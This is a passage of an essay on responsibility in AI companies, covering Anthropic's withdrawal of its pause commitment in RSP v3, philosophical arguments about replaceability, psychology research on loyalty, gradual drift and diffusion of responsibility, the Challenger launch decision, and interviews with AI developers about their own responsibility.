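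His case against a unilateral pause rests on what he calls a "grey zone", a period when a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince anyone else that they are dangerous. He expects this period to last a long time. A company that paused during it would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and some competitors would use the pause to raise money and recruit.

Finally, Karnofsky denies that the aim was ever for one developer to pause alone. METR's original proposal for such policies, which he helped develop, suggested that a developer might continue if others were creating unacceptable risks. That developer would then have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. He accepts that people got the impression that the promise was firmer, and he says Anthropic is responsible for that.

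The point about distorted judgement is the most persuasive of these, since an employee gains little by admitting it. But Anthropic could have kept the promise and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must get an outside review of its Risk Reports only once its models are far more capable. Karnofsky admits that the requirement should ideally start earlier, and says the late start is partly because the team ran out of time to refine it. Anthropic later gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for such reviews, which reduces the problem.

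Karnofsky's argument about the grey zone is a good reason not to pause automatically at a line drawn in 2023, but a weaker reason to remove the line before reaching it. He considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed its exception, but feared other companies would conclude they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Some may have concluded that anyway. If Anthropic had waited, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, when it used the exception. Now it can discuss that risk in a regular report, where fewer people are likely to notice.

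### The broken promise

Some critics cared less about the merits of version 3.0 than about the promise it withdrew. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust. He points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made its commitments, so Karnofsky was explaining the withdrawal of a promise others had made.

One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalled that in almost every conversation he had with Anthropic employees about the company's promises, they told him the RSP was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Another found Karnofsky's remarks consistent over the years, but a third disagreed, citing Karnofsky's report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If the first commenter is right, the provision for revising the policy does not settle what Anthropic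 had promised, because people reasonably rely on what a company's staff tell them as well as on the text.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader asked where he had called the policy empty beforehand. That is a fair question for a cynic, but the people who believed in the policy have the best complaint.

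Karnofsky objects to the idea that loosening a commitment is dishonourable in itself. He wants people to ask only whether the new policy is better. But a commitment is supposed to give you a reason to keep it even when breaking it looks better. If Anthropic would pause only when pausing seemed best anyway, promising to pause added nothing. Quinn's self-torturer needed a fixed stopping point for the same reason. Karnofsky's best reply is that Anthropic had never properly chosen a stopping point, since it left the higher levels largely undefined. He also says he wants "some friction" when a company revises such a policy, so he and his critics disagree partly about how much friction there should be.

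### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Anthropic's argument about pausing alone resembles the *replaceability argument*, the claim that doing a harmful job is not wrong, or is less wrong, if someone else would otherwise do it. The company had moved towards this argument before 2026. In 2023 it refused to use other companies' models as an excuse, but by version 2.2 of its policy it was saying that it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

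OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Much of the press coverage focused on this clause. OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as one of the framework's main risk categories. Steven Adler, the former safety researcher, complained that OpenAI's published list of changes didn't mention that it no longer required safety tests of some fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a particular use.

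The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He distinguished the claim that someone else would do the job from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. He answered the second claim by imagining a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's whole bowl, he has plainly harmed someone. If each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl, no villager would notice any one bandit's theft, yet they all go hungry. Glover argued that each bandit should count the tiny harm he does to each person as a fraction of the total, not as nothing.

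The same answer rebuts Anthropic's footnote. A small increase in the risk of a catastrophe is still an increase, and one chance in a thousand of a million deaths is as bad, on average, as a thousand deaths. The footnote shows at most that Anthropic would be less to blame than its rivals.

Glover took the claim about replacement more seriously. If another scientist would build the same weapon just as quickly, one scientist's refusal saves nobody directly. Its value then depends on side effects, such as encouraging colleagues to refuse too. These effects can be large or close to zero, and someone who judges acts only by their results has to accept that.

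Bernard Williams rejected this argument. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he described George, an unemployed chemist in poor health with small children. An older colleague offers him work on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague says the research will go ahead without him and the next candidate would pursue it with more zeal. A utilitarian, who wants the best overall result, should tell George to accept. Williams thought George could rightly refuse, because a person is specially responsible for what he does himself, and his deepest commitments are not really his own if he must drop them whenever other people's plans change which action would have the best result.

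Utilitarians reply that George sacrifices the people his more zealous rival will help to kill in order to keep his own hands clean. Williams later answered that refusing isn't necessarily self-indulgent, because George may be thinking about the weapons and not about his own purity. This convincingly defends George's motive, but it doesn't help the victims. Another difficulty with taking the job is that George would do some good there only by being less productive than his rival, and he could hardly tell his employer so. A designer who joins an AI company to improve its safeguards has a better case, because she can do the job well and openly, at least as long as the company wants good safeguards.

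Parfit's example of the *harmless torturers*, from *Reasons and Persons*, applies more directly to a whole industry. At first, each of a thousand torturers turns a switch a thousand times on his own victim's machine. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought the torturers plainly act wrongly, because of what they do together.

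AI companies could reason like the torturers. If five of them each say that pausing alone would make no difference, none will pause. But Parfit's view also gives Anthropic some support, because he held that people who could achieve a benefit together ought to do their part if they believe enough others will do theirs. Anthropic's remaining promise to match competitors that have strong safeguards fits this condition quite well.

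The weakness of Anthropic's position is that somebody usually has to go first before others believe that enough will follow. The company's record gives some reason to hope that others would follow, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like the RSP within months of its publication. But copying a document is easier than copying a pause, and no leading company had tried a long pause under such a policy when Anthropic dropped the promise.

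The replaceability argument is more useful for deciding what to do than for excusing what one has already done. A hired killer is no less guilty because his client would otherwise have hired someone else, and Kutz would say the same of the Dresden navigator. But someone deciding whether to take or keep a job should consider what will happen if she refuses, especially if the work is mostly good and the question is who will do it most carefully.

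### Putting numbers on a replacement

Suppose a company plans to release a model, and a careful designer must decide whether to stay and work on its safeguards. She thinks the chance of a serious accident, which would injure 1,000 people, is 4 per cent if she stays and 6 per cent if a less careful person replaces her. (All the figures are invented.) The expected number of injuries is therefore 40 if she stays and 60 if she leaves, so she should stay.

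This assumes that the company will certainly replace her. Suppose it has only a 70 per cent chance of finding someone in time, and otherwise has to release a more limited model with a 1 per cent chance of an accident. The expected number of injuries if she leaves is then 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45, so staying is still slightly better.

| Her assumptions | Injuries if she stays | Injuries if she leaves | Better choice |
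|---|---|---|---|
| 4% risk with her, replacement certain | 40 | 60 | Stay |
| 4% risk with her, 70% chance of a replacement | 40 | 45 | Stay |
| 4% risk with her, 50% chance of a replacement | 40 | 35 | Leave |
| 5% risk with her, 70% chance of a replacement | 50 | 45 | Leave |

The last row differs from the second by one percentage point, and she cannot measure her own effect that precisely. Her estimate may also be biased, because her salary, shares and friendships all make her want to stay, and it is pleasant to believe that one is more careful than the next person. The argument also requires her to believe that the company could easily replace her skill but not her conscience. Both may be true, but they are an odd combination, and she should be suspicious of herself for believing them together.

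The table also omits some effects of staying. If she is very good at her job, the company may release its next model sooner. Her name may also reassure customers and recruits who would otherwise ask harder questions, if she is known for her caution. She can reduce her bias by writing down her estimates before she knows the result, asking a friend with no stake in the company to check them, and deciding now what evidence would make her leave.

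Anthropic's claim about pausing has the same structure. It depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, how quickly they would fill the gap, and how much its safety research is worth. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of any of these, because a pause could cost it a great deal of money. Investors have since valued the company at $965 billion. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't neutral either. These interests are a reason for people outside the company to make the same estimates, and for Anthropic to publish its own in enough detail for them to do so, though they don't show that he or the company is wrong.

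### Whether an author must defend her rule

A person who writes a commitment might later have a duty to defend it, a duty to explain why the company withdrew it, or no special duty at all. The case for no duty is that the company made the promise and its board had the power to change it. An architect does not have to object every time an owner moves a wall, but she should speak up if she knows the wall holds up the roof. The person who wrote a safety rule is in a similar position, because she usually knows better than her successors what the rule protects against.

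That knowledge does not commit her to defending the rule forever. She may learn that it was a mistake, and if she still defends it because she wrote it, she is being loyal to her own work and not to the people it was meant to protect. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious design had he known how people would treat later changes. If he believes this, he was right to say so. But before an author gives up a rule, she should check that the danger it addressed has shrunk or that something else now guards against it. In Anthropic's case the danger had not shrunk, and the replacement relies mainly on publicity.

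The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of promises in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) helps to explain what else she owes. He distinguishes promises from other ways of leading people to expect something. If I led you to rely on my doing something but never promised to do it, I may be able to meet my obligation by warning you in time that I won't, or by making up for your loss. But if I gave you a firm assurance because you wanted one, I should normally do what I said unless you release me, even if I could warn you in time.

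Anthropic's text allows for revision, so it looks like the weaker kind of undertaking, but what its employees reportedly told people in conversation sounds much more like the stronger kind. An employee who told a sceptic to hold the company to the RSP should therefore go back to that person and explain what happened, as the drafter of Google's weapons pledge should have done with her recruits. The employee cannot keep the promise on Anthropic's behalf, but she could have argued against withdrawing it.

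Karnofsky promised less, because he did not yet work at Anthropic, but he had helped persuade people that policies like this were worth having. He has largely met his duty to explain the change. He took "significant responsibility" for it, listed his own mistakes and answered hostile questions at length. The one important gap is that he says a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances but has not published what they are. He says he has described them in a private document, which he may one day adapt for the public. He does not trust himself to turn them into a binding rule, which is reasonable, but he could publish them without binding anyone. People who used to rely on the old stopping point would then at least know what he thinks should replace it.

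## Experiments on loyalty, small steps and shared blame

Karnofsky noticed, and said publicly, that Anthropic's old policy was putting pressure on his judgement. Most people in his position would notice less. Psychologists have tested whether loyalty makes an employee slower to report a colleague, whether a limit moved in small steps attracts less attention than one moved all at once, and whether each approver takes less care when others are approving too. The evidence that shared approval reduces care is fairly good. The evidence on small steps is poor, and one of the two researchers who wrote the best-known study no longer believes its results.

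### Loyalty and the willingness to report

*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five studies with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In one, 142 people first wrote short essays. Half argued that being just matters more than being loyal, and half argued the reverse. They then imagined witnessing seven offences, from the theft of a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report the culprit. The average rating was 4.98 among those who had defended justice and 4.47 among those who had defended loyalty.

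The essays made almost no difference when the culprit was a stranger (5.48 against 5.37), but they made a difference of nearly a full point when he was a close relative (4.44 against 3.56). The averages were 5.61 and 5.02 for embezzling $1,000 from an employer, the offence closest to an engineer's work.

People who have just argued that justice matters more than loyalty may feel obliged to give answers that match. To reduce this problem, Waytz and his colleagues repeated the experiment with 151 people and presented the essays and the offences as two separate studies. Only three participants reported any suspicion. The gap shrank slightly, to 4.67 against 4.30, and for embezzlement it could no longer be clearly distinguished from chance.

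The last study came closest to real behaviour. In it, 157 people wrote about fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, then saw a careless piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant. The researchers asked whether that person had broken the rules and whether to block him from future studies. On the combined 7-point scale, the fairness group averaged 4.36 and the loyalty group 3.72. But the culprit was anonymous, and participants risked nothing by informing on him. An engineer who reports her manager knows him and probably has to keep working with him.

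Waytz and colleagues also asked 135 people to recall a time when they had reported someone they knew or kept quiet. Fairness played a part in the decisions of 44 of the 61 who reported and 4 of the 74 who kept quiet. Loyalty played a part for 14 of those who reported and 36 of those who kept quiet. People may remember whichever value makes them look best, so this is weak evidence about their motives at the time. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, acknowledge that the evidence for moral motives among whistleblowers is mixed.

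Treating the decision as a choice between fairness and loyalty also leaves out Larmer's point that someone can report wrongdoing out of loyalty. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that potential whistleblowers weigh competing loyalties, and that an employer can make reporting easier by reminding staff of the larger groups they belong to. For example, a safety engineer belongs to a team, a company and a profession. If her manager mentions only the team, she will find it harder to report a colleague.

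### When loyalty makes people more honest

Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016), in *Blind loyalty*, gave people a chance to cheat for their group. In the first of their nine studies, 57 participants at an American university met in groups of three. Some groups discussed loyalty for ten minutes and signed a pledge to each other, while the rest discussed globalization. Everyone then worked alone on 20 number puzzles and reported their score. Each puzzle they reported solving earned 25 cents for them and for each partner. They thought nobody could check, but the researchers later matched each report to the discarded answer sheet. In the loyalty groups, 20 per cent had exaggerated their scores, compared with 44 per cent in the others.

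The pledge in that study mentioned "the principles of honor and integrity", and those words alone might have made people honest. A later study with 108 participants used a pledge without those words and added groups that discussed loyalty but signed nothing. About a fifth to a quarter of participants cheated, whether they had signed the pledge or only discussed loyalty, compared with half of those who had discussed globalization. So the wording of the pledge does not seem to explain the result.

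The researchers then added competition between groups. The table shows the share of people who cheated.

| Participants | Competition | More loyal | Less loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 fraternity members | Low | 23% | 55% |
| | High | 66% | 42% |
| 208 people online | Low | 31% | 65% |
| | High | 51% | 60% |
| 209 people online | Low | 40% | 66% |
| | High | 60% | 56% |

"More loyal" refers to fraternity members who gave themselves the highest possible loyalty rating, and to online participants whom the researchers had assigned to discuss and pledge loyalty.

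Hildreth and colleagues state in their abstract that loyal people cheated more when competition was high, but their data don't fully support this. Only the fraternity study shows a large gap in that direction, and a gap of that size would turn up about one time in twelve even if loyalty made no difference. In the online studies, loyal participants and the others cheated about equally under competition. All three studies do show that competition removed the good effect of loyalty.

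Their explanation is that thinking about loyalty brings honesty to mind, unless the group clearly needs its members to win. This is plausible, but there is reason to doubt the first part. When 25 laboratories repeated a well-known experiment using the same kind of puzzle, reminding people of the Ten Commandments did not reduce cheating.

If the second half is right, it matters a good deal for AI companies, because their staff usually know what the company needs. The engineers at Volkswagen in 2006 knew that managers wanted a diesel engine for the American market. An employee who hears every week that a rival is about to launch is in something like the high-competition condition, so her employer should not count on loyalty to keep her honest.

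Hildreth and his colleagues found that more loyal fraternity members were more willing to say they would report a hazing incident. This appears to conflict with what Waytz and his colleagues found about reporting, but they had made people choose between loyalty and fairness. A fraternity member who thinks that hazing disgraces the house does not have to make that choice.

### The pennies in the jar

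Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tested whether people accept others' dishonesty more readily when it grows slowly. Their 76 participants looked at pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies. Each picture came with an estimate, which participants could approve by signing a statement that it was accurate to within 10 per cent. Approving paid 4 per cent of the estimate, so inflated estimates paid more. The computer checked one time in ten, and anyone who had approved a bad estimate lost $5.

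For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, they rose by about 40 cents a round to $14. Both groups saw the same estimates in the last six rounds. Participants who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 per cent of these estimates, compared with 24 per cent among those who had seen the jump.

In a second experiment, 74 people gave their own estimates in place of the last few approvals. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after a gradual rise and $10.23 after a jump. This suggested that gradual change had affected what people perceived as well as what they were willing to approve.

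The experiment would suit a report on quiet changes well, since a reviewer who approves a filter's new cut-off is doing much the same job. But the stakes were tiny. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and risked an average penalty of 50 cents, so dishonesty was worth about six cents. More seriously, the result may not be true. Max Bazerman took part in a direct replication of one of the studies, which did not confirm the original finding. In February 2025 he wrote on the Many Co-Authors page for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, which records where the paper's data came from, that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them.

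### The findings against Francesca Gino

That page exists because of what happened to Bazerman's co-author, Francesca Gino, who became a professor at Harvard Business School. *A post mortem on the Gino case* (2025) quotes the researcher Zoé Ziani, who tried and failed to replicate a 2014 paper of Gino's, and found serious anomalies when she compared its data with her own. In 2023 the blog Data Colada published evidence of tampering in four other papers. According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success* (2025), an article in The Atlantic, Harvard's internal report on those four concluded that Gino had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly". She has consistently denied any wrongdoing. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025.

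Neither the penny-jar paper nor *Blind loyalty* is among the four papers. But Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four penny-jar studies, and according to Many Co-Authors, Bazerman never had the raw data. That history and a failed replication make the penny-jar paper too doubtful to rely on.

*Blind loyalty* is in a better position because no misconduct finding concerns it and it names its first author, John Angus Hildreth, as the person who holds the data. However, to test whether loyalty brings ethics to mind, Hildreth and his colleagues adapted a word puzzle from a 2012 paper by Gino, Bazerman, Dan Ariely and others. That paper is one of the four, and its journal has retracted it. Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an academic scandal* describes substantial evidence of fraud in two of the studies behind it, by Gino in one and Ariely in the other. Both deny it. The puzzle could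 still be a sound measure, but independent researchers should repeat the loyalty experiments before anyone bases a policy on them.

### A slippery slope or a cliff

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues studied people's own misconduct in *The Slippery Slope* (2015), and Gino had no part in the work. The Association for Psychological Science's summary, *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, reports that across four experiments, getting away with minor infractions made it easier for people to justify more serious ones. People who faced gradually larger temptations were more likely to act unethically than people who met a large one abruptly. The researchers suggest in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope* that a person may excuse a small lapse by telling herself that nobody got hurt or that everyone does it, and then use the same excuse for a slightly larger one.

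According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill*, the researchers also reduced the effect by inducing what they call a *prevention focus*, a vigilant state of mind in which people concentrate on avoiding mistakes.

Nils Köbis and colleagues reached the opposite result in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017). Their participants played the head of a company competing for a public contract and could bribe the official who would award it. Some could offer a severe bribe, such as a private holiday, straight away. Others first had the chance to offer something smaller, such as a banquet. Across four experiments, people were more likely to offer the severe bribe when they could do it at once than when they had already offered smaller ones. The prize was the same either way. Köbis and his colleagues suggest that people find it easier to justify one bad act to themselves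 than a series of them.

Both results could be right. Someone who bribes an official knows what she is doing each time, so she may feel ashamed with each new bribe. A slightly generous score on a puzzle is easier to overlook. If this explains the different results, small steps are most dangerous when each one is ambiguous, as most changes to an AI system's limits are. But this is a guess, and the experiments do not show that people in general drift into wrongdoing by small steps.

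Even an alert reviewer will miss the total change if she compares each cut-off only with the previous one, so the case against small steps doesn't have to depend on psychology.

### The seizure on the intercom

John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) reports the classic experiment on shared responsibility. New York University students came to discuss the problems of college life. Each sat alone in a small room and talked to the others over an intercom, supposedly to avoid embarrassment. One of the others mentioned that he sometimes had seizures. Later he began to stammer, asked for help and made choking sounds. All the other voices were recordings, but the student did not know that.

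| Other listeners the student believed in | Students | Helped before the fit ended | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students could not see or hear how anyone else was reacting, so those who waited were not copying others who stayed calm. Many who had not reported the fit seemed worried. Their hands trembled, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these students felt less responsible because they thought others were listening too. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

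A single listener helped 85 per cent of the time. If five people each have a 31 per cent chance of helping, and they act independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent. With two people at 62 per cent each, it is 86 per cent. The victim would therefore have been about as safe with five witnesses as with one. Extra approvers can similarly add little to a review.

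Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) later combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and also found that the presence of others made each person less likely to help. The effect was modest, averaging about a third of a standard deviation, and was weaker when the situation was clearly dangerous. This may be because people recognise such emergencies faster and witnesses sometimes give each other courage.

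Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In about nine out of ten, at least one bystander stepped in, and this was more likely when more bystanders were present. A victim in the street therefore does better with a crowd than Darley and Latané's figures imply. But people on a street can see the fight and each other, whereas an engineer who has doubts about a threshold usually cannot see whether anyone is hurt or whether a colleague has already raised the concern.

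Insiya Hussain and colleagues (2019) tested the idea at work, with a field study in a large company followed by experiments. They found that employees were less likely to tell a manager about a problem when they believed their colleagues knew about it too. This is the most relevant finding for a software team, because a problem that everyone on the team has noticed may still be unreported.

### How people excuse themselves

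The psychologist Albert Bandura described eight ways of thinking that let people with ordinary moral standards do harm they would normally condemn, without feeling guilty. He called this *moral disengagement*.

| Mechanism | What the person does | Example from engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the act as serving a good cause | An engineer loosens a filter so that her company can stay ahead of less careful rivals |
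| Euphemistic labelling | Gives it a harmless name | Audi staff called the program behind Volkswagen's defeat device the "acoustic function" |
| Advantageous comparison | Compares it with something worse | A team defends a weak safety test by pointing to a competitor that runs none |
| Displacement of responsibility | Attributes it to an authority | An engineer calibrates cheating software and says that his managers wanted it |
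| Diffusion of responsibility | Attributes it to the group | Each of four approvers thinks of a rule as the committee's decision |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | Avoids learning about the harm, or plays it down | An engineer raises a cut-off and never looks at the requests that now get through |
| Dehumanization | Thinks of the victims as less than people | A team refers to suicidal users only as "edge cases" |
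| Attribution of blame | Says the victims brought it on themselves | A developer blames a crash on the pedestrian for crossing in the wrong place |

Bandura tested two of these with Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson in 1975. Students supervised a group of decision-makers and punished bad decisions with what they believed were electric shocks. The students chose stronger shocks when they thought they shared responsibility for the level, and even stronger ones if they had overheard someone describe the group as animals.

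It is harder to show that moral disengagement explains what people do at work. An employee who says "everyone does it" may have thought so before she acted, in which case the thought helped cause the act, or she may have come up with it afterwards, when someone asked. The two look the same in an interview, and most workplace evidence comes from questionnaires.

The list is also easy to misuse, because some of these thoughts are sometimes true. A loosened filter may serve a good cause, and a competitor's worse record may be relevant. Calling such a claim "moral disengagement" does not refute it. The list is more useful for checking one's own reasoning. An engineer who catches herself saying "edge cases" can replace the phrase with "people who told us they wanted to die" and see whether she still agrees with the sentence.

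### The O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, were supposed to seal each joint, with the second as a backup. The morning was unusually cold, and cold rubber is slow to spring back into a gap.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the decision and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She found that NASA managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people had assumed that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. But the idea of an acceptable joint had changed. Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*, in which a group gradually accepts departures from its own standard because earlier ones did no visible harm.

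Under the original design, no hot gas should have reached the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They calculated that a ring could lose more rubber than that and still seal, and noted that a second ring sat behind it. NASA accepted the risk and flew again. When more erosion appeared, the engineers had a precedent and a figure to compare it with. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found soot that had blown past a first ring. That April, gas burned through a first ring in another joint and damaged the second. Vaughan argues that each time, the group noticed a sign of danger, officially recognised it, analysed it, officially accepted the risk and launched.

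Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. Suppose, for illustration, that each launch had a 4 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of 24 safe launches in a row would be 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last, so its record was compatible with a risk that nobody would have accepted if told of it beforehand.

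In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned his managers in a memo that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the evening before the launch, the forecast was far below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the rings on that cold flight a year earlier. Boisjoly and his colleagues told NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F.

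NASA's Lawrence Mulloy, who was in charge of the boosters, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The company's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, another engineer, argued their case again. Then a senior manager, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind. Four managers decided to recommend the launch and did not poll the engineers. Thiokol's representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the recommendation, so another manager signed it in Utah.

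The engineers weakened their case by showing NASA only the flights on which the rings had been damaged. One of those had been on a warm day, so temperature did not seem to matter much. Data on the undamaged flights were also available that evening, but nobody combined the two sets until the commission did so later. Damage had occurred on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four of the colder ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage was about one in 300.

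Vaughan's account explains the years from 1981 to 1985 very well. It is less convincing about the final evening, when the engineers had plainly stopped regarding the risk as normal. Boisjoly said afterwards that managers had reversed the usual question and wanted proof that the launch was unsafe. The earlier decisions made this easier, because Thiokol's own engineers had helped to justify flying with damaged rings and now had to explain why the next flight was different. But the managers still had a choice. Lund knew what his engineers thought and had agreed with them an hour earlier, and "management hat" is a very clear example of what Bandura called displaced responsibility.

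### What carries over to teams that work together for years

Vaughan chose a case that she knew had ended in disaster. NASA accepted many other faults that never killed anyone, and some of those decisions were presumably right, since an agency that grounded the shuttle for every surprise would not have flown it. A single case can show how a standard slips, but not how often that leads to harm. The experiments compare groups fairly, but their participants were mostly strangers who spent less than an hour together and had a few dollars at stake.

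Long acquaintance probably strengthens the pull of loyalty, as the gap between relatives and strangers in the reporting studies suggests. But it may also help, because colleagues who trust each other can say "this looks wrong to me" with little risk, which the students on the intercom could not do. Professionals also have written duties, and records where they can look up what the limit used to be, though all these protections work only if someone uses them.

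The limited evidence from professionals differs partly from the laboratory results. In one set of experiments, financial executives were willing to misreport earnings when their chief financial officer was kind to employees and relaxed about results, whether or not the misreporting had built up gradually. Auditors who judged the same decisions did not react to the gradual build-up either, but they saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer was unpleasant. If this holds elsewhere, reviewers may be watching for the wrong kind of manager, because people seem more willing to bend a rule for someone they like.

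Of the three effects, diffusion of responsibility applies best to changes in an AI system's ethical limits. It has held up through decades of testing, Hussain and her colleagues found something very similar in a workplace, and the conditions that weaken it, such as obvious danger, are usually missing when somebody edits a configuration file. The evidence on loyalty supports the narrower claim that its effect depends on what the group seems to want. The Challenger disaster is better evidence on small steps than any of the experiments, but it is only one case.

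### An excuse or a duty

Suppose an engineer notices a filter letting through more than it should, assumes one of her five colleagues has reported it, and says nothing. Most people in her position might have done the same, but that does not necessarily mean that the blame belongs to the situation rather than to her.

Four of the 13 students who believed four others were listening did help before the fit ended. The situation made helping less likely but not impossible, and the engineer could have sent a message. But if most decent people would have kept quiet, her silence is poor evidence that she is unusually careless. Her colleagues should not treat her as if she were, though they can still ask her to explain her silence.

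The excuse is better when the weakness affects what a person notices, because blame normally requires knowledge, and someone who honestly fails to see that a limit has drifted lacks it. But we blame a driver who falls asleep and hits a cyclist if he felt drowsy and drove on, even though he was unaware of what was happening at the moment of the crash. Philosophers call this *tracing*, because it follows the blame back to an earlier moment when the person could have prevented the failure. An engineering manager who knows that reviewers rely on each other, and still sends a 200-page document to five departments with a single box to tick, is like the drowsy driver.

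In 2005, Manuel Vargas pointed out a difficulty with tracing. When we look for the earlier moment, we often find that the person could not reasonably have foreseen what it would lead to. This is a good excuse for a junior engineer who made the third of four small changes and had never heard of the first two. It is a much weaker one for the people who run safety reviews, who can be expected to know the history of their field. After 1986, and certainly after Vaughan's book, they had been warned. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting that foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the craft. The investigators cited Vaughan's work and found that the agency had repeated the pattern. By then its managers could no longer say, as those of the 1980s could, that nobody had described the pattern to them.

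A duty to guard against a weakness makes sense only if guarding against it works, and there is some evidence that it does, at least partly. Arthur Beaman and colleagues (1978) taught one group of students about research on the bystander effect. Two weeks later, students from both groups each came across a person who seemed to need help, while with a companion who ignored that person. About 43 per cent of the students who had been taught about the effect stopped, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

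Good intentions are therefore not enough, particularly since the pressures that weaken a person's judgement also make it seem sound to her. The duty is mainly to set up checks in advance. A team can name someone to watch for drift and ask somebody with no friends on the team to review the results twice a year. Most of this falls to managers, because they control the procedure. An engineer who cannot change it can at least ask, in writing, what the cut-off was a year ago.

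## What AI developers say about their own responsibility

An engineer will ask what a filter's cut-off was a year ago only if she thinks the cut-off is her responsibility. Researchers have interviewed well over a hundred people who build AI about what they think they are responsible for. Most think they mean well, and many say that the important decisions are someone else's to make. The interviews give some idea of what an ordinary designer can see of her product and what she thinks she is allowed to stop, but they can't establish whether those decisions really are someone else's.

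### Forty developers, just before ChatGPT

Tricia Griffin, a researcher at Maastricht University, interviewed 40 developers in several parts of the world between February and October 2022 and published the results with Brian Green and Jos Welie. She found most of the developers on LinkedIn and ten through other participants. She asked them not to discuss particular companies or projects, to protect them from their employers.

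The developers blamed harmful AI on inexperience rather than malice. Seventeen said their occupation was neither ethical nor unethical, mainly because it was so new that nobody had thought about the question. Several called an algorithm "just a tool", which leaves the moral questions to whoever uses it. But developers also described deciding how much fairness to trade for safety, and one remarked that no government would ever tell them which group to favour. Griffin and her colleagues call this *veiled agency*, because the person making a moral decision sees it as a technical one. A developer could easily see moving a cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 the same way.

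Griffin also asked the developers whether they could pause a project, or pull a component out of use, while someone investigated a possible harm, and whether developers in their position should be able to.

| Answer | Can do it now | Ought to be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17 | 16 |
| Only by raising it with a manager | 13 | 18 |
| No | 7 | 1 |
| Not asked | 3 | 5 |

Nearly half of the developers she asked said they had the power to stop something, which counts against the idea that programmers are helpless. Slightly more than half thought a developer should only raise concerns and leave the decision to others. That isn't necessarily evasive, because removing a component can hurt people who rely on it, and developers said this particularly worried them once a system was in use. However, these answers are about what developers believe they could do, and only seven mentioned cases in which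 developers had actually halted a project for ethical reasons.

Twenty-seven developers had been unsure, at some point in the previous five years, about the right thing to do with a model or data set. Griffin asked everyone where they had gone for help, or would go. Fifteen named colleagues, eleven named their managers, and nine said there was nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned a code of ethics, although organisations have published nearly a hundred for AI. Four developers had known what was right but could not do it, and three of them left the team or the company.

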